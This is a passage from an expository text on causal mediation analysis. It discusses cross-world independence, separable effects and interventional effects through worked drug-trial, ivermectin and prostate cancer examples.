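Suppose that $p_0$, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are all 0.5. The mediation formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the bounds are 0 and 1. Two models, both with M(0) and M(1) as independent fair coins, reach these bounds. In the first, Y(1, 0) is 1 for exactly the people with M(0) = 0, and Y(1, 1) is 1 for exactly the people with M(0) = 1, so everyone's Y(1, M(0)) is 1. The second model swaps the two groups, so everyone's Y(1, M(0)) is 0. In an experiment on the active treatment, both models produce fair coins for M and for Y.

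The bounds can also be informative. The same reasoning applies to the drug trial with its side effects, where we add the overlaps for the four combinations of L and M:

| On the standard drug | Proportion of patients | Recovery rate on the new drug | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side effect, adheres | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| No side effect, doesn't adhere | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
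| Side effect, adheres | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Side effect, doesn't adhere | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |

The average outcome with only A→Y active is between 0.52 and 1. The baseline is 0.508, so the effect along A→Y is between 0.012 and 0.492. Assuming cross-world independence gives the exact value 0.200, but the trial shows that the effect is positive even if we don't assume it.

### The river blindness example

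Robins and colleagues' hypothetical ivermectin study shows how cross-world independence can fail in a plausible setting. A stands for taking part in the trial, M for taking ivermectin and Y for keeping good vision. Outside the trial, people's inclination to seek medical care influences who buys the drug. In the trial, who takes the drug is random, and this inclination influences only who visits the clinic.

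To see the consequences, suppose that chance decides who takes part in the trial and that half the population is inclined to seek care. The other numbers are also invented:

| | Inclined, in trial | Not inclined, in trial | Inclined, outside | Not inclined, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking ivermectin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of good vision with ivermectin | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
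| Chance of good vision without ivermectin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Among trial participants who take ivermectin, 70% keep good vision. The rate would also be 70% if an experimenter gave ivermectin to every participant, because the random draw balances the two kinds of people. Outside the trial, the rate among people who take ivermectin is 50%, and it would still be 50% if an experimenter gave the drug to everyone there, because inclination doesn't affect vision without the clinic. Without ivermectin, the rate is 40% both in and outside the trial. An experimenter who can set A and M in any combination therefore finds no confounding between ivermectin and vision.

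The natural direct effect concerns a population that has access to the clinic but takes ivermectin as it would have outside the trial. Half of the people outside the trial take the drug, so the mediation formula gives

$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.4=0.55.$$

Inclined people would keep good vision with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the others with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, so the true average is 0.61. The baseline rate outside the trial is 0.45, so the natural direct effect is 0.16, while the formula gives 0.10. The formula's value is too low because the people who would buy ivermectin are also the ones who would use the clinic. The bounds on the average outcome, 0.20 and 0.90, contain both the true average and the one the formula implies.

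Suppose instead that clinic visits depend on living near the clinic, and that where people live is unrelated to whether they buy ivermectin. If half the people live near the clinic and the other numbers stay the same, every experiment on A and M gives the same results as before, but the mediation formula is correct. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter would have to open the clinic to people outside the trial, which means changing one component of A without the others.

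### What "the true causal graph" means

In both versions of the ivermectin study, the graph A→M→Y plus A→Y correctly predicts the results of every experiment on A and M, so under the weaker reading it is a correct causal graph in both. Under the reading that requires independent errors, it is correct only if clinic visits depend on distance. If they depend on inclination, the correct graph also has a two-headed arrow between M and Y.

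So the phrase "the true causal graph" is incomplete until we say which independences a missing arrow stands for. This matters for the recanting district criterion because it takes the two-headed arrows as given. The criterion correctly classifies the natural direct effect as unidentifiable if the graph includes M ↔ Y, but leads to the value 0.10 if the graph omits that arrow. A researcher who looks for confounding separately among trial participants and among people outside the trial will find none, and so will have no reason to draw the arrow.

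### When cross-world independence is plausible

According to Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, researchers often equate cross-world independence with the absence of a variable that treatment affects and that influences both mediator and outcome, like L in the drug trial. The two conditions are equivalent only if the errors are independent. The ivermectin study has no such variable, yet cross-world independence still fails. A scoping review, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, still presents the two conditions as one assumption, as does *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, a study of bystander CPR.

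Andrews and Didelez use the term "cross-world confounder" for a hidden variable that links M(0) to Y(1, m) but does not link any two counterfactuals from the same intervention. Their example is knee replacement surgery, which may improve older people's quality of life by helping them walk faster. They imagine a gene that damages knee joints and also slows healing. Without surgery, the gene reduces walking speed. With surgery, the artificial joint removes that effect, but the gene now causes scarring, which lowers quality of life. No study has found a gene with all these properties.

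Robins and Richardson give a similar example about smoking. A substance in the body lowers blood pressure unless nicotine blocks its receptor, and damages the arteries only if other chemicals in tobacco smoke are present. They note Robins's earlier remark that realistic cases are hard to construct, and leave readers to judge whether theirs is realistic. In all three examples, the treatment switches off a hidden variable's influence on the mediator and switches on its influence on the outcome. This exact pattern may be rare, but cross-world independence also fails if the hidden variable has other influences, so the exact pattern is only the case in which experiments cannot detect the failure.

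How wrong the formula is depends on two things. In Andrews and Didelez's model with a continuous outcome, the error equals

$$\beta_5\times\mathrm{Cov}(U,M(0)),$$

where U is the hidden variable and $\beta_5$ is the amount by which U changes the mediator's effect on the outcome under the active treatment. The ivermectin numbers follow the same rule. In the trial, ivermectin raises the chance of good vision by 0.5 for inclined people and by 0.1 for the others, a difference of 0.4. The covariance between inclination and M(0) is 0.15. The product is 0.06, the gap between 0.61 and 0.55. If the drug's benefit did not depend on inclination, the formula would be correct despite the hidden variable.

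Andrews and Didelez computed the error for 327,680 parameter combinations they considered plausible for the knee example. With a binary outcome, the formula was off by at most about 0.04. This is small in absolute terms, but in the worst case it was almost 70% of the effect. With a continuous outcome, the error reached 3.3 points on a scale where surgery itself could change quality of life by up to 10 points. Errors grew with the interaction between surgery, walking speed and the gene. The bounds were much wider than the errors because they allow for every possible cross-world dependence, not only the dependence due to this gene. In the worst binary case, they ran from −0.42 to 0.57.

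Cross-world independence is sufficient for identification but not necessary. Robins and Greenland showed that the weaker reading is enough if the treatment's direct effect on each person, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), is the same for every m. The natural direct effect then equals the controlled direct effect, which experiments can measure. This condition fails in the ivermectin study because the clinic helps only people who take the drug.

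Andrews and Didelez recommend that researchers use subject knowledge to look for variables that act on the mediator under one treatment and on the outcome under the other. They also recommend reporting the bounds where possible, since these show how much of a result depends on the untestable assumption.

### The dispute over structural equations

Researchers disagree about whether to assume independent errors. One argument in favour, which Robins and Richardson describe without endorsing, is that dependence between counterfactuals of different variables always comes from common causes, which belong in the graph, so the errors are independent once the graph includes all of them. On this view, the ivermectin example shows only that its graph is wrong. A more practical argument in favour, from *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, is that reading a graph as structural equations lets researchers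 use a simple graphical rule to check which cross-world independences it implies.

Richardson, Robins and Pearl debated the question publicly in *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations* (2010). Pearl argued that counterfactuals get their meaning from the laws of physics, before anyone thinks of an intervention. Newton, for example, attributed the tides to the moon without considering how to move it. Pearl added that such knowledge is useful because it is not tied to one manipulation and can serve many future ones. Richardson replied that he and Robins objected to untestable assumptions that produce identification results, not to counterfactuals themselves. He argued that in epidemiology and the social sciences, hardly anyone knows enough to justify assuming independent errors. A researcher who assumes them claims to know more than anyone could learn by randomizing every variable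 in the graph.

This objection draws on the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which means a causal question should correspond to an intervention that someone could perform, at least in principle. Pearl's counter-slogan is "causation before manipulation". In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) objects that the older slogan has stopped some researchers from calling sex or race causes.

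Robins and Richardson concede that the line between testable and untestable assumptions is less sharp than it sounds. Many experiments are unethical or infeasible. The results of those that researchers do run apply to another population only if the two populations are comparable, and researchers must assume that the intervention changes nothing except its target. These problems concern whether we can carry out or trust an experiment, whereas no experiment on A and M could test cross-world independence.

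*Does causal mediation analysis need to have an interventionist interpretation?*, a more recent blog post on the website of Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, defends natural effects. In its example, scientists study a disease caused by a single mutation. Mediation analysis suggests that one protein matters little and another a lot, so they develop a drug that targets the second protein and test it in a randomized trial. The analysis is useful even though nobody can divide the mutation into parts that act on different proteins. The post argues that researchers should be able to publish natural effects if they discuss what the results mean in practice. It reports that Didelez disliked the idea but would not police it, and that Richardson disagreed more strongly. The example supports using mediation analysis to choose the next experiment, since the drug trial would expose a wrong choice. It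 gives less support to treating a natural effect as a final result.

Didelez (2026) now uses a framework that describes only the distributions under different interventions, so cross-world quantities cannot be expressed in it. She suggests that before any mediation analysis, researchers should estimate the effects of a randomized treatment on everything relevant that happens afterwards, such as adherence, side effects and the use of other medicines. In the drug trial, this would show that the new drug causes more side effects and lowers adherence from 0.82 to 0.56.

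## Splitting the treatment into separate components

An experimenter who opened the clinic to people outside the ivermectin trial would change one part of the treatment and leave the rest as it was. Robins and Richardson based a general approach to mediation on such interventions. They think of a treatment as a set of components that act along different paths, and ask what would happen if someone set the components to different values. Researchers now call the effects of these components separable effects, which are defined without nested counterfactuals or interventions on the mediator.

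### Nicotine-free cigarettes

The approach grew out of an example that Pearl used to defend natural effects. Researchers run a trial in which smokers either continue smoking (A=1) or quit (A=0), and record who develops high blood pressure (M) and who has a heart attack (Y). A manufacturer then removes the nicotine from cigarettes. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes have no effect on blood pressure. If all smokers switched to the new cigarettes, they would have the blood pressure of people who had quit, but would still inhale the other toxins. Their heart attack rate would be the average of Y(1, M(0)), which Pearl computes with the mediation formula.

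Robins and Richardson noticed that the intervention in this example changes cigarettes and does not set anyone's blood pressure. They added two variables to the graph, N for exposure to nicotine and O for exposure to the other components. A now points to N and O, N points to M, and both O and M point to Y. In the trial's data, A, N and O always have the same value, because smokers are exposed to both components and quitters to neither. We want the rate of Y under do(N=0, O=1), an ordinary intervention on two variables.

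No participant had N=0 and O=1, so positivity fails, and this would normally end the calculation. But the missing arrows allow us to combine the two arms of the trial:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(m,y\mid do(N=0,O=1))&=P(m\mid N=0)\;P(y\mid O=1,m)\\
&=P(m\mid N=0,O=0)\;P(y\mid N=1,O=1,m)\\
&=P(m\mid A=0)\;P(y\mid A=1,m).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the truncated factorization for the expanded graph. In the second line, we can add O=0 to the first factor because O has no influence on M, and N=1 to the second because N has no influence on Y except through M. The third line holds because N and O always equal A in the data. Summing over m gives

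$$E[Y(n=0,o=1)]=\sum_m E[Y\mid A=1,M=m]\;P(M=m\mid A=0).$$

This is the mediation formula again, derived without assuming cross-world independence. In the expanded graph, M(0) is M(n=0) and Y(1, m) is Y(o=1, m). Both occur under a single intervention, N=0 and O=1, so they are independent even under the weaker reading of the graph.

### The four-arm trial

The formula rests on two conditions:

- Blood pressure has the same distribution on nicotine-free cigarettes as after quitting: P(m | N=0, O=1) = P(m | N=0, O=0).
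- At each level of blood pressure, the heart attack rate is the same on nicotine-free and normal cigarettes: P(y | N=0, O=1, m) = P(y | N=1, O=1, m).

According to *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019), Robins proposed in a 2016 talk to think of such conditions using a trial with four arms, one for each combination of N and O. The smoking trial contains two of these arms. Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can run the arm that uses them, check both conditions and compare the heart attack rate with the predicted one.

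A prediction could fail in the ivermectin example, where the components are how people get ivermectin (by random assignment or by choice) and whether they can visit the clinic. In the missing arm, people choose for themselves and can visit the clinic. Half of them take ivermectin, the same share as outside the trial, so the first condition holds. But most of those who take it are inclined to seek care, and 82% of them would keep good vision. The formula uses the trial's 70%, so the second condition fails, and in a large enough sample the overall rate of good vision would be 61% instead of the predicted 55%.

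Until someone runs the missing arm, the two conditions are as unverified as cross-world independence. Even if the test succeeded, the other toxins might raise blood pressure in some people and lower it in equally many others, so the first condition could hold although individuals' values changed. The trial would still measure the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes correctly, but that effect might differ from the natural direct effect.

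### Which component causes the side effect?

In the drug trial, the side effect L influences both adherence and recovery. Suppose that the new drug differs from the standard one in two ways. Patients have to take it more often, which lowers adherence, and it contains a stronger ingredient, which helps them recover. Call the dosing schedule N and the ingredient O. A company wants to know how patients would fare with the new ingredient on the old schedule, that is, with N=0 and O=1. The answer depends on what causes the additional side effects. Robins and Richardson distinguish three possibilities:

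1. Only N affects L, for example because frequent doses irritate the stomach. Side effects then occur at the standard drug's rate, and

$$E[Y(n=0,o=1)]=\sum_{l,m}E[Y\mid A=1,l,m]\;P(m\mid A=0,l)\;P(l\mid A=0).$$

2. Only O affects L, for example because the ingredient is toxic. The last factor becomes P(l | A=1).

3. Both affect L. The last factor becomes P(l | N=0, O=1), which the trial cannot provide, because no patient received this combination.

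Let s be the side-effect rate with the new ingredient on the old schedule. Patients without the side effect would recover with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and those with the side effect would recover with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. The average recovery probability across all patients is 0.76 − 0.26s.

| What affects side effects | Side-effect rate s | Average recovery | Difference from the standard drug |
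|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule only | 0.2 | 0.708 | +0.200 |
| Ingredient only | 0.6 | 0.604 | +0.096 |
| Both | Unknown | 0.500 to 0.760 | −0.008 to +0.252 |

All three rows fit the two-arm trial data equally well, so the company needs pharmacological knowledge to choose one. A small additional trial of the mixed drug would be more reliable. It would only have to record side effects, since the existing arms provide the other two factors.

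None of the rows gives the natural direct effect, because L is a recanting witness for it. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) therefore objects that, with an intermediate variable like L, splitting the treatment changes the causal question and the separable effects no longer capture the indirect effect. This objection is fair if the researcher wants to know about mechanisms, but the company is choosing between drugs it could make, and the separable effect directly measures how their outcomes differ.

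### One component for each arrow

The first two rows of the table describe rival hypotheses, at most one of which is true. Under independent errors, however, the trial identifies both 0.708 and 0.604, as the averages for two different path-specific effects. Robins and Richardson reconcile the two views by splitting the treatment further. Among the components in their cigarette example, only tar directly affects L, only nicotine directly affects M, and only the remaining toxins directly affect Y. Removing nicotine and tar then gives one effect, and removing only nicotine gives the other.

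Robins and colleagues call the general version an edge-expanded graph. It replaces each arrow from A to a child with a path from A through a new component to that child. Each component has a single child and always equals A in the data. Suppose a new coating causes the drug's additional side effects, the schedule directly affects only adherence, and the ingredient directly affects only recovery. These three components have eight possible combinations, which correspond to the eight identifiable combinations in the Markovian model. A trial with one arm for each could check the six recovery rates that the edge g-formula predicts for combinations nobody has taken.

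Robins and colleagues prove that this correspondence is general. In a structural equation model, a nested counterfactual without a recanting witness equals the outcome of an intervention on the components of the edge-expanded graph. The effect along A→M→Y, for example, uses

$$Y(0,L(0),M(1,L(0)))=Y(a_L=0,\,a_M=1,\,a_Y=0).$$

Without a witness, each child of the treatment needs only one treatment value, which its own component can supply. But the counterfactual for A→L→Y alone requires the same patient to take the drug with both the old and the new coating, which none of the eight arms provides.

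The theorem reduces identifying a path-specific effect to a standard problem, computing the effect of an intervention on several variables. If the edge-expanded graph has no hidden common causes, the weaker reading is enough to identify all $2^p$ combinations for a treatment with $p$ children. If it does have them, we can use the standard algorithm for total effects, but we must also check that all the components pointing into the same district have the same value in the intervention. Otherwise we would need to observe the district in patients whose components have different values, and the data contain no such patients. This check is another form of the recanting district criterion.

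The algorithm of Malinsky and colleagues also gives each arrow its own copy of the treatment, but only as a mathematical device. Here the components must be real parts of the treatment, or the eight-arm trial would be as impossible as the nested counterfactual.

### Prostate cancer and competing events

Stensrud, Young and colleagues apply separable effects to competing events, which make the outcome of interest impossible. Their example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), an estrogen that doctors have used against prostate cancer. It suppresses testosterone, which should reduce deaths from the cancer, but it also promotes blood clotting, which can increase deaths from heart disease. Because a man who dies of heart disease cannot then die of prostate cancer, DES could appear to protect against the cancer merely by increasing deaths from heart disease.

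The mediator is death from other causes, so a controlled direct effect would require an intervention that prevents all such deaths. The separable direct effect instead compares placebo with a hypothetical drug that suppresses testosterone as DES does but has no effect on deaths from other causes. Similar treatments exist, such as castration and drugs that block the hormonal signal for testosterone production. For the opposite combination, the paper suggests DES with added testosterone, so all four arms are conceivable.

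The researchers used data from an old randomized trial, with 127 patients on placebo and 125 on high-dose DES. They adjusted for age, daily activity, hemoglobin and previous cardiovascular disease, and estimated the risk of dying of prostate cancer within three years by two methods:

| Treatment | Formula with a model for each factor | Reweighted patients |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.21 | 0.23 |
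| Hypothetical drug without the effect on other deaths | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| DES | 0.14 | 0.17 |

By the first method, DES reduces the risk by 0.07, of which 0.06 is the separable direct effect and 0.01 comes from the increase in other deaths. By the second method, other deaths also account for 0.01. So most of the reduction seems to be a real effect on the cancer, though the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the risk is 0.08 to 0.20 on DES and 0.15 to 0.28 on placebo. The split would also be wrong if an unmeasured factor, such as smoking, affected both kinds of death.

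The components need not act on entirely separate variables. Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings*, consider intensive treatment for high blood pressure, which may injure the kidneys. One component acts on receptors in the kidneys, and the other lowers blood pressure throughout the body. Lower blood pressure can affect both kidney injury and survival, so the effect of the second component on kidney injury mixes direct and indirect paths. The effect of the first component is still useful because it compares the current therapy with a version that does not act on the kidney receptors. If both components directly affected blood pressure, however, the two-arm trial would not identify the effects, as in the third row of the drug table.

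*Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) extends these methods to treatments that continue over time. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) discusses outcomes that exist only for survivors, such as quality of life. If one component affects survival and the other does not, researchers can fix the first and study the effect of the second among the people who would then be alive. *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) finds that the formulas for separable and natural effects are the same in its setting. A reader who rejects cross-world assumptions can therefore use published estimates of natural effects, but only if the treatment can plausibly be split.

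### When the treatment is hard to split

Separate treatment components can be hard to find, even when they are easy to name. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) suggests splitting chemotherapy into a component that causes toxicity and one that affects survival, for example by killing cancer cells. But much of the toxicity comes from killing healthy cells by the same mechanism. Stensrud, Young and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with statins, which may reduce both deaths and dementia by lowering cholesterol. To separate the two effects, they imagine an implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. They warn that it is hard to judge whether the conditions for identifying the effects of such remote interventions hold in existing data.

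Robins and Richardson construct an even harder case. Suppose nicotine is the only harmful chemical in cigarettes. It raises blood pressure by binding to receptors in the neck and damages arteries by binding to identical receptors in the heart. A microscopic cage around the receptors in the neck could keep nicotine away from them. But in this story the body also produces nicotine, and the cage would block that too, so it would change more than the effect of smoking. Robins and Richardson therefore propose attaching a chemical tag to the nicotine in cigarettes and building a cage that blocks only tagged molecules. Both sides of the dispute over manipulation could cite the untagged version, one to reject the direct effect as meaningless and the other to defend it.

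*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) concludes that separable effects cannot generally replace natural effects, because they answer a different question and require a meaningful split of the treatment. The separable effect seems the better target for a drug that a company can reformulate, since a later trial can check the estimate. But nobody knows how to divide a treatment such as a single genetic mutation, so there is no experiment to run in that case.

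## Substitute effects that remain estimable when a recanting witness is present

A researcher who faces a recanting witness and cannot split the treatment must either add assumptions about the witness until the original effect becomes identifiable or replace that effect with a similar one that the data already determine.

### Treating the witness and the mediator as one block

The crudest substitute treats the witness and the mediator as a single joint mediator. In the drug trial, this gives two familiar effects, a gain of 0.200 along A→Y and a combined loss of 0.132 along the three paths through side effects or adherence. Identifying them still requires cross-world independence, now between Y(1, l, m) and the pair L(0), M(0).

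A doctor can't tell from the block how much of the loss comes from poor adherence. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017) note in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* that researchers can sometimes separate out the effect through whichever mediator comes first. But researchers who measure two mediators at the same time often don't know which one influences the other. If the mediators also share an unmeasured cause, the data cannot show how much of the effect runs through the first.

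### Interventional effects

Natural effects use the adherence that this particular patient would have had on the other drug. An interventional effect uses a lottery instead. Let G(0) be a random draw from the distribution of adherence on the standard drug, so that in the trial every patient has an 82% chance of drawing "adheres". G(1) is a draw with the new drug's rate, 56%. If there are baseline covariates, each patient's draw comes from the distribution among people with the same covariates. The effects are

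$$IDE=E[Y(1,G(0))]-E[Y(0,G(0))],\qquad IIE=E[Y(1,G(1))]-E[Y(1,G(0))].$$

Robins discussed the average outcome under such a lottery in 2003, and several groups then used it to define direct and indirect effects. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins gave the most widely used version in 2014 and showed that it remains identifiable when a variable like L is present.

The reason is that a lottery is independent of everything else about the patient. Cross-world independence, which researchers had to assume for M(0), holds for G(0) by construction. So

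$$E[Y(a,G(a'))]=\sum_m\Big(\sum_l E[Y\mid a,l,m]\,P(l\mid a)\Big)P(m\mid a').$$

The inner sum is the recovery rate if an experimenter gave everyone drug a and set adherence to m. The formula also holds when L shares a hidden exogenous variable with M or with Y, but not both, provided that M and Y do not share one.

Take the new drug with the standard drug's adherence rate. Patients without the side effect recover with probability 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.728, and those with it recover with probability 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.564. Since 60% have the side effect, the average is 0.6296. The other averages follow in the same way:

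| Drug | Chance of drawing "adheres" | Average recovery with the lottery | Average recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.56 | 0.5568 | 0.576 |
| New | 0.82 | 0.6296 | Not identifiable |
| Standard | 0.82 | 0.4952 | 0.508 |

The interventional indirect effect is 0.5568 − 0.6296 = −0.0728, and the direct effect is 0.6296 − 0.4952 = 0.1344. They add up to 0.0616, but the new drug's total effect is 0.068.

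The last column explains the gap. Patients with the side effect adhere less often and also gain less from adhering. The lottery assigns adherence without regard to the side effect, so some of it goes to patients who benefit little. This lowers recovery by 0.0192 on the new drug and by 0.0128 on the standard one, and the difference between these losses is the missing 0.0064. Course notes from the University of Washington explain that when an experimenter sets only the treatment, a patient's mediator depends on the patient's own value of L, while the lottery depends only on baseline covariates.

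The interventional effects do not closely approximate the natural ones here either. If the model is Markovian, the trial implies that the natural direct effect is between 0.112 and 0.128, and that the matching natural indirect effect, with the new drug in both terms, is between −0.060 and −0.044. Each interventional effect lies outside the corresponding range. Vansteelandt and Daniel expect the two kinds of effect to be close if the baseline covariates predict the mediator well, because the lottery then gives most patients roughly the mediator value they would have had anyway.

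Estimates of the direct and indirect effects can add up to the total effect even when both are wrong. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* warns that leaving L out of the calculation can create confounding between mediator and outcome. In the drug trial, leaving it out gives an incorrect direct effect of 0.150 and an incorrect indirect effect of −0.082, which add up to exactly the total effect of 0.068.

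### Several mediators

Vansteelandt and Daniel repaired the sum by treating L and M as two mediators, each with its own lottery, and keeping track of the link between them. Their decomposition of the drug's effect has four parts:

| Part | What changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The drug, while each patient draws a pair (L, M) from patients on the standard drug | +0.2000 |
| Through L | The chance of drawing the side effect rises from 0.2 to 0.6, with adherence at 0.82 | −0.0656 |
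| Through M | The chance of drawing adherence falls from 0.82 to 0.56, with the side effect at 0.6 | −0.0728 |
| Leftover | The link between L and M changes from that on the standard drug to that on the new one | +0.0064 |

All patients take the new drug in the last three rows. The parts add up to 0.068, and the effect through M equals the interventional indirect effect computed above. The researcher doesn't need to know whether side effects influence adherence or the other way round. Each indirect effect covers all paths on which its mediator comes last before the outcome. In the drug trial, the part through L covers A→L→Y, and the part through M covers A→M→Y and A→L→M→Y.

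The leftover term measures how the treatment changes the dependence between the mediators. The covariance of L and M is −0.064 on the standard drug and −0.096 on the new one, and multiplying the change by the interaction coefficient, −0.2, gives 0.0064. Vansteelandt and Daniel expect this term to be small in many studies. In linear models, it is nonzero only if the mediators interact and the treatment changes one mediator's effect on the other. The drug trial doesn't meet the second condition, since the side effect lowers adherence by 0.4 on both drugs. The term is still not zero, because a binary side effect varies more among patients when 60% have it than when 20% do.

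Sometimes the leftover term is the most interesting part. Vansteelandt and Daniel consider socioeconomic status and survival from breast cancer, with cancer stage at diagnosis and treatment as mediators. If doctors treat women at the same stage differently depending on their status, the resulting difference in survival appears in the leftover term.

*Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* applies the method to body mass index and depression. It estimates how much lower the risk of diabetes in pregnancy would be among women with childhood adversity if their body mass index had the same distribution as that of women with little adversity. *Interventional Approach for Path-Specific Effects* (Lin and VanderWeele, 2017) extends the lottery idea to arbitrary paths.

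### An indirect effect that affects nobody

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, asked whether these quantities measure mediation. A treatment has a mediated effect on a person if it changes their mediator and that change alters their outcome. Miles therefore requires any measure of an indirect effect to be zero if no one has a mediated effect (the null criterion), and to have the right sign if all mediated effects are in the same direction (the monotonicity criterion). The natural indirect effect meets both criteria, but the interventional indirect effect meets neither when a recanting witness is present, even in a Markovian model.

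The proof uses a population with two types of patient. Here each type makes up half the population:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the side effect | Only on the standard drug | Only on the new drug |
| Adheres to the standard drug | 90% | 10% |
| Adheres to the new drug | The same 90% | The other 90% |
| Recovers on the standard drug | If adherent | Never |
| Recovers on the new drug | If adherent | Always |

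Adherence affects recovery for type 1, but the drug doesn't change their adherence. The drug changes adherence for everyone of type 2, whose recovery doesn't depend on it. Nobody recovers or fails to recover because of a drug-induced change in adherence, so the natural indirect effect is zero.

The lottery mixes the types. Adherence is 50% on the standard drug and 90% on the new one. With everyone on the new drug, the recovery rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 under the new drug's lottery and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 under the standard drug's. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.20. The direct effect is 0.50, which is already the whole total effect. With a proportion π of type 2 patients, and an adherence rate β in place of 90%, the interventional indirect effect is

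$$\pi(1-\pi)(2\beta-1),$$

which can come arbitrarily close to −1/4 or 1/4.

Miles also tried to fix the measure by letting the random draw depend on L. One version still fails the null criterion, and the other equals the natural indirect effect, so it is not identifiable. Even when the graph has no L, the measure fails the criterion if researchers accept only the weaker reading of the graph, which does not assume cross-world independence.

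The measure passes under additional conditions:

| Condition | Zero if nobody is affected | Right sign if all effects agree | Natural effect also identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the drug changes some patients' adherence and adherence matters to some patients, at least one patient has a mediated effect | Yes | No | No |
| Adherence matters to every patient | Yes | Unknown | No |
| L and M do not interact in their effect on Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
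| A and M do not interact in their effect on Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The treatment has separate components for M and Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Miles proves the results in the second and last rows for graphs without a witness. In the last three rows the substitute is reliable, but the researcher doesn't need it. It clearly adds something only in the second row, but a researcher would rarely know that adherence matters to every patient.

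### What defenders of interventional effects say

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such a counterexample in 2017. They argued that it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", because no one whose mediator responds to the treatment could also have an outcome that responds to the mediator.

This is a fair reply to the null criterion, but the first row of the table shows that it does not cover the sign. Suppose that 40% of patients are of type 1, 50% of type 2, and 10% adhere only to the new drug and recover only if they adhere. Let β be 0, so that type 1 patients never adhere and type 2 patients adhere only to the standard drug. The new drug now helps a tenth of patients through adherence and harms nobody that way. Adherence is 50% on the standard drug and 10% on the new one, and half of the patients on the new drug depend on it. The interventional indirect effect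 is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.20. (A formula in Miles's proof omits a factor and would give −0.15, but the conclusion is the same.)

Real populations can also contain less extreme mixtures. Vansteelandt and Daniel had already described one, in which smoking during pregnancy raises the risk of asthma only in children with a particular genotype. If a programme reduced smoking only among mothers whose children lack that genotype, it would prevent no asthma through smoking, yet the interventional effect through smoking would not be zero. The leftover term in their decomposition accounts for the discrepancy, so they advise interpreting it together with the interventional effect.

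Their main defence is that interventional effects are relevant to policy. In one of their examples, a genetic variant influences both smoking and lung cancer. Nobody can give carriers the smoking habits they would each have had without the variant, but a programme could shift the distribution of smoking among them. A presentation by ViCBiostat (2020), an Australian biostatistics centre, makes the same argument. The effects are also meaningful when nobody can intervene on the exposure, as with race. A researcher can ask how much of a health disparity would remain if a disadvantaged group had the same distribution of the mediator as an advantaged one.

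Miles agrees with much of this but objects to calling an interventional effect a mechanism. Such an effect compares two policies that assign a treatment and then a random mediator value, which may be exactly the right comparison for disparities research. In data on HIV patients in Nigeria, the estimated effect of the choice between two drug regimens through adherence was 0.0014, which was not statistically significant. Miles argues that even the exact value of this effect would not show that adherence mediates the effect for any patient without further assumptions.

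The policy interpretation also depends on whether a realistic policy would resemble the lottery. A clinic that raised adherence to 82% would probably succeed mostly with patients who have no side effects. These patients also gain the most from adhering, so recovery would exceed the 0.6296 predicted under the lottery.

### Sending noise along the arrows

Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, tries to keep the mechanistic meaning but gives up the requirement that an effect describe something a person could do. Intermediate confounding is the problem that L causes. Audit studies of discrimination inspired the proposal. In these studies, researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which changes what the employer learns about an applicant's race without changing anybody's race.

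Díaz applies this idea to the arrows of a graph. The treatment A keeps its value, but the arrows out of A transmit a random draw from the distribution of A among people with the same covariates. If the arrows matter, this noise weakens the association between A and Y. In the drug trial, where a fair coin assigns A, the covariance of A and Y is 0.25 × 0.068 = 0.017. With noise on all three arrows out of A, the covariance is zero, so the drug's causal influence on this scale is 0.017. Díaz requires such measures to meet a null criterion and a monotonicity criterion, as Miles does for indirect effects, and proves that the path-specific versions meet the null criterion separately for each path.

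Gong and Zhu (2021) had proposed something similar in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*. They give the variables on the chosen path an independent copy of their exogenous variables. For A→L→Y among patients on the standard drug, Y then depends on a new draw of the side effect at the new drug's rate, while adherence depends on the patient's own side effect. A recanting witness doesn't prevent estimation, because the two values of L no longer belong to the same patient.

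### Recanting twins

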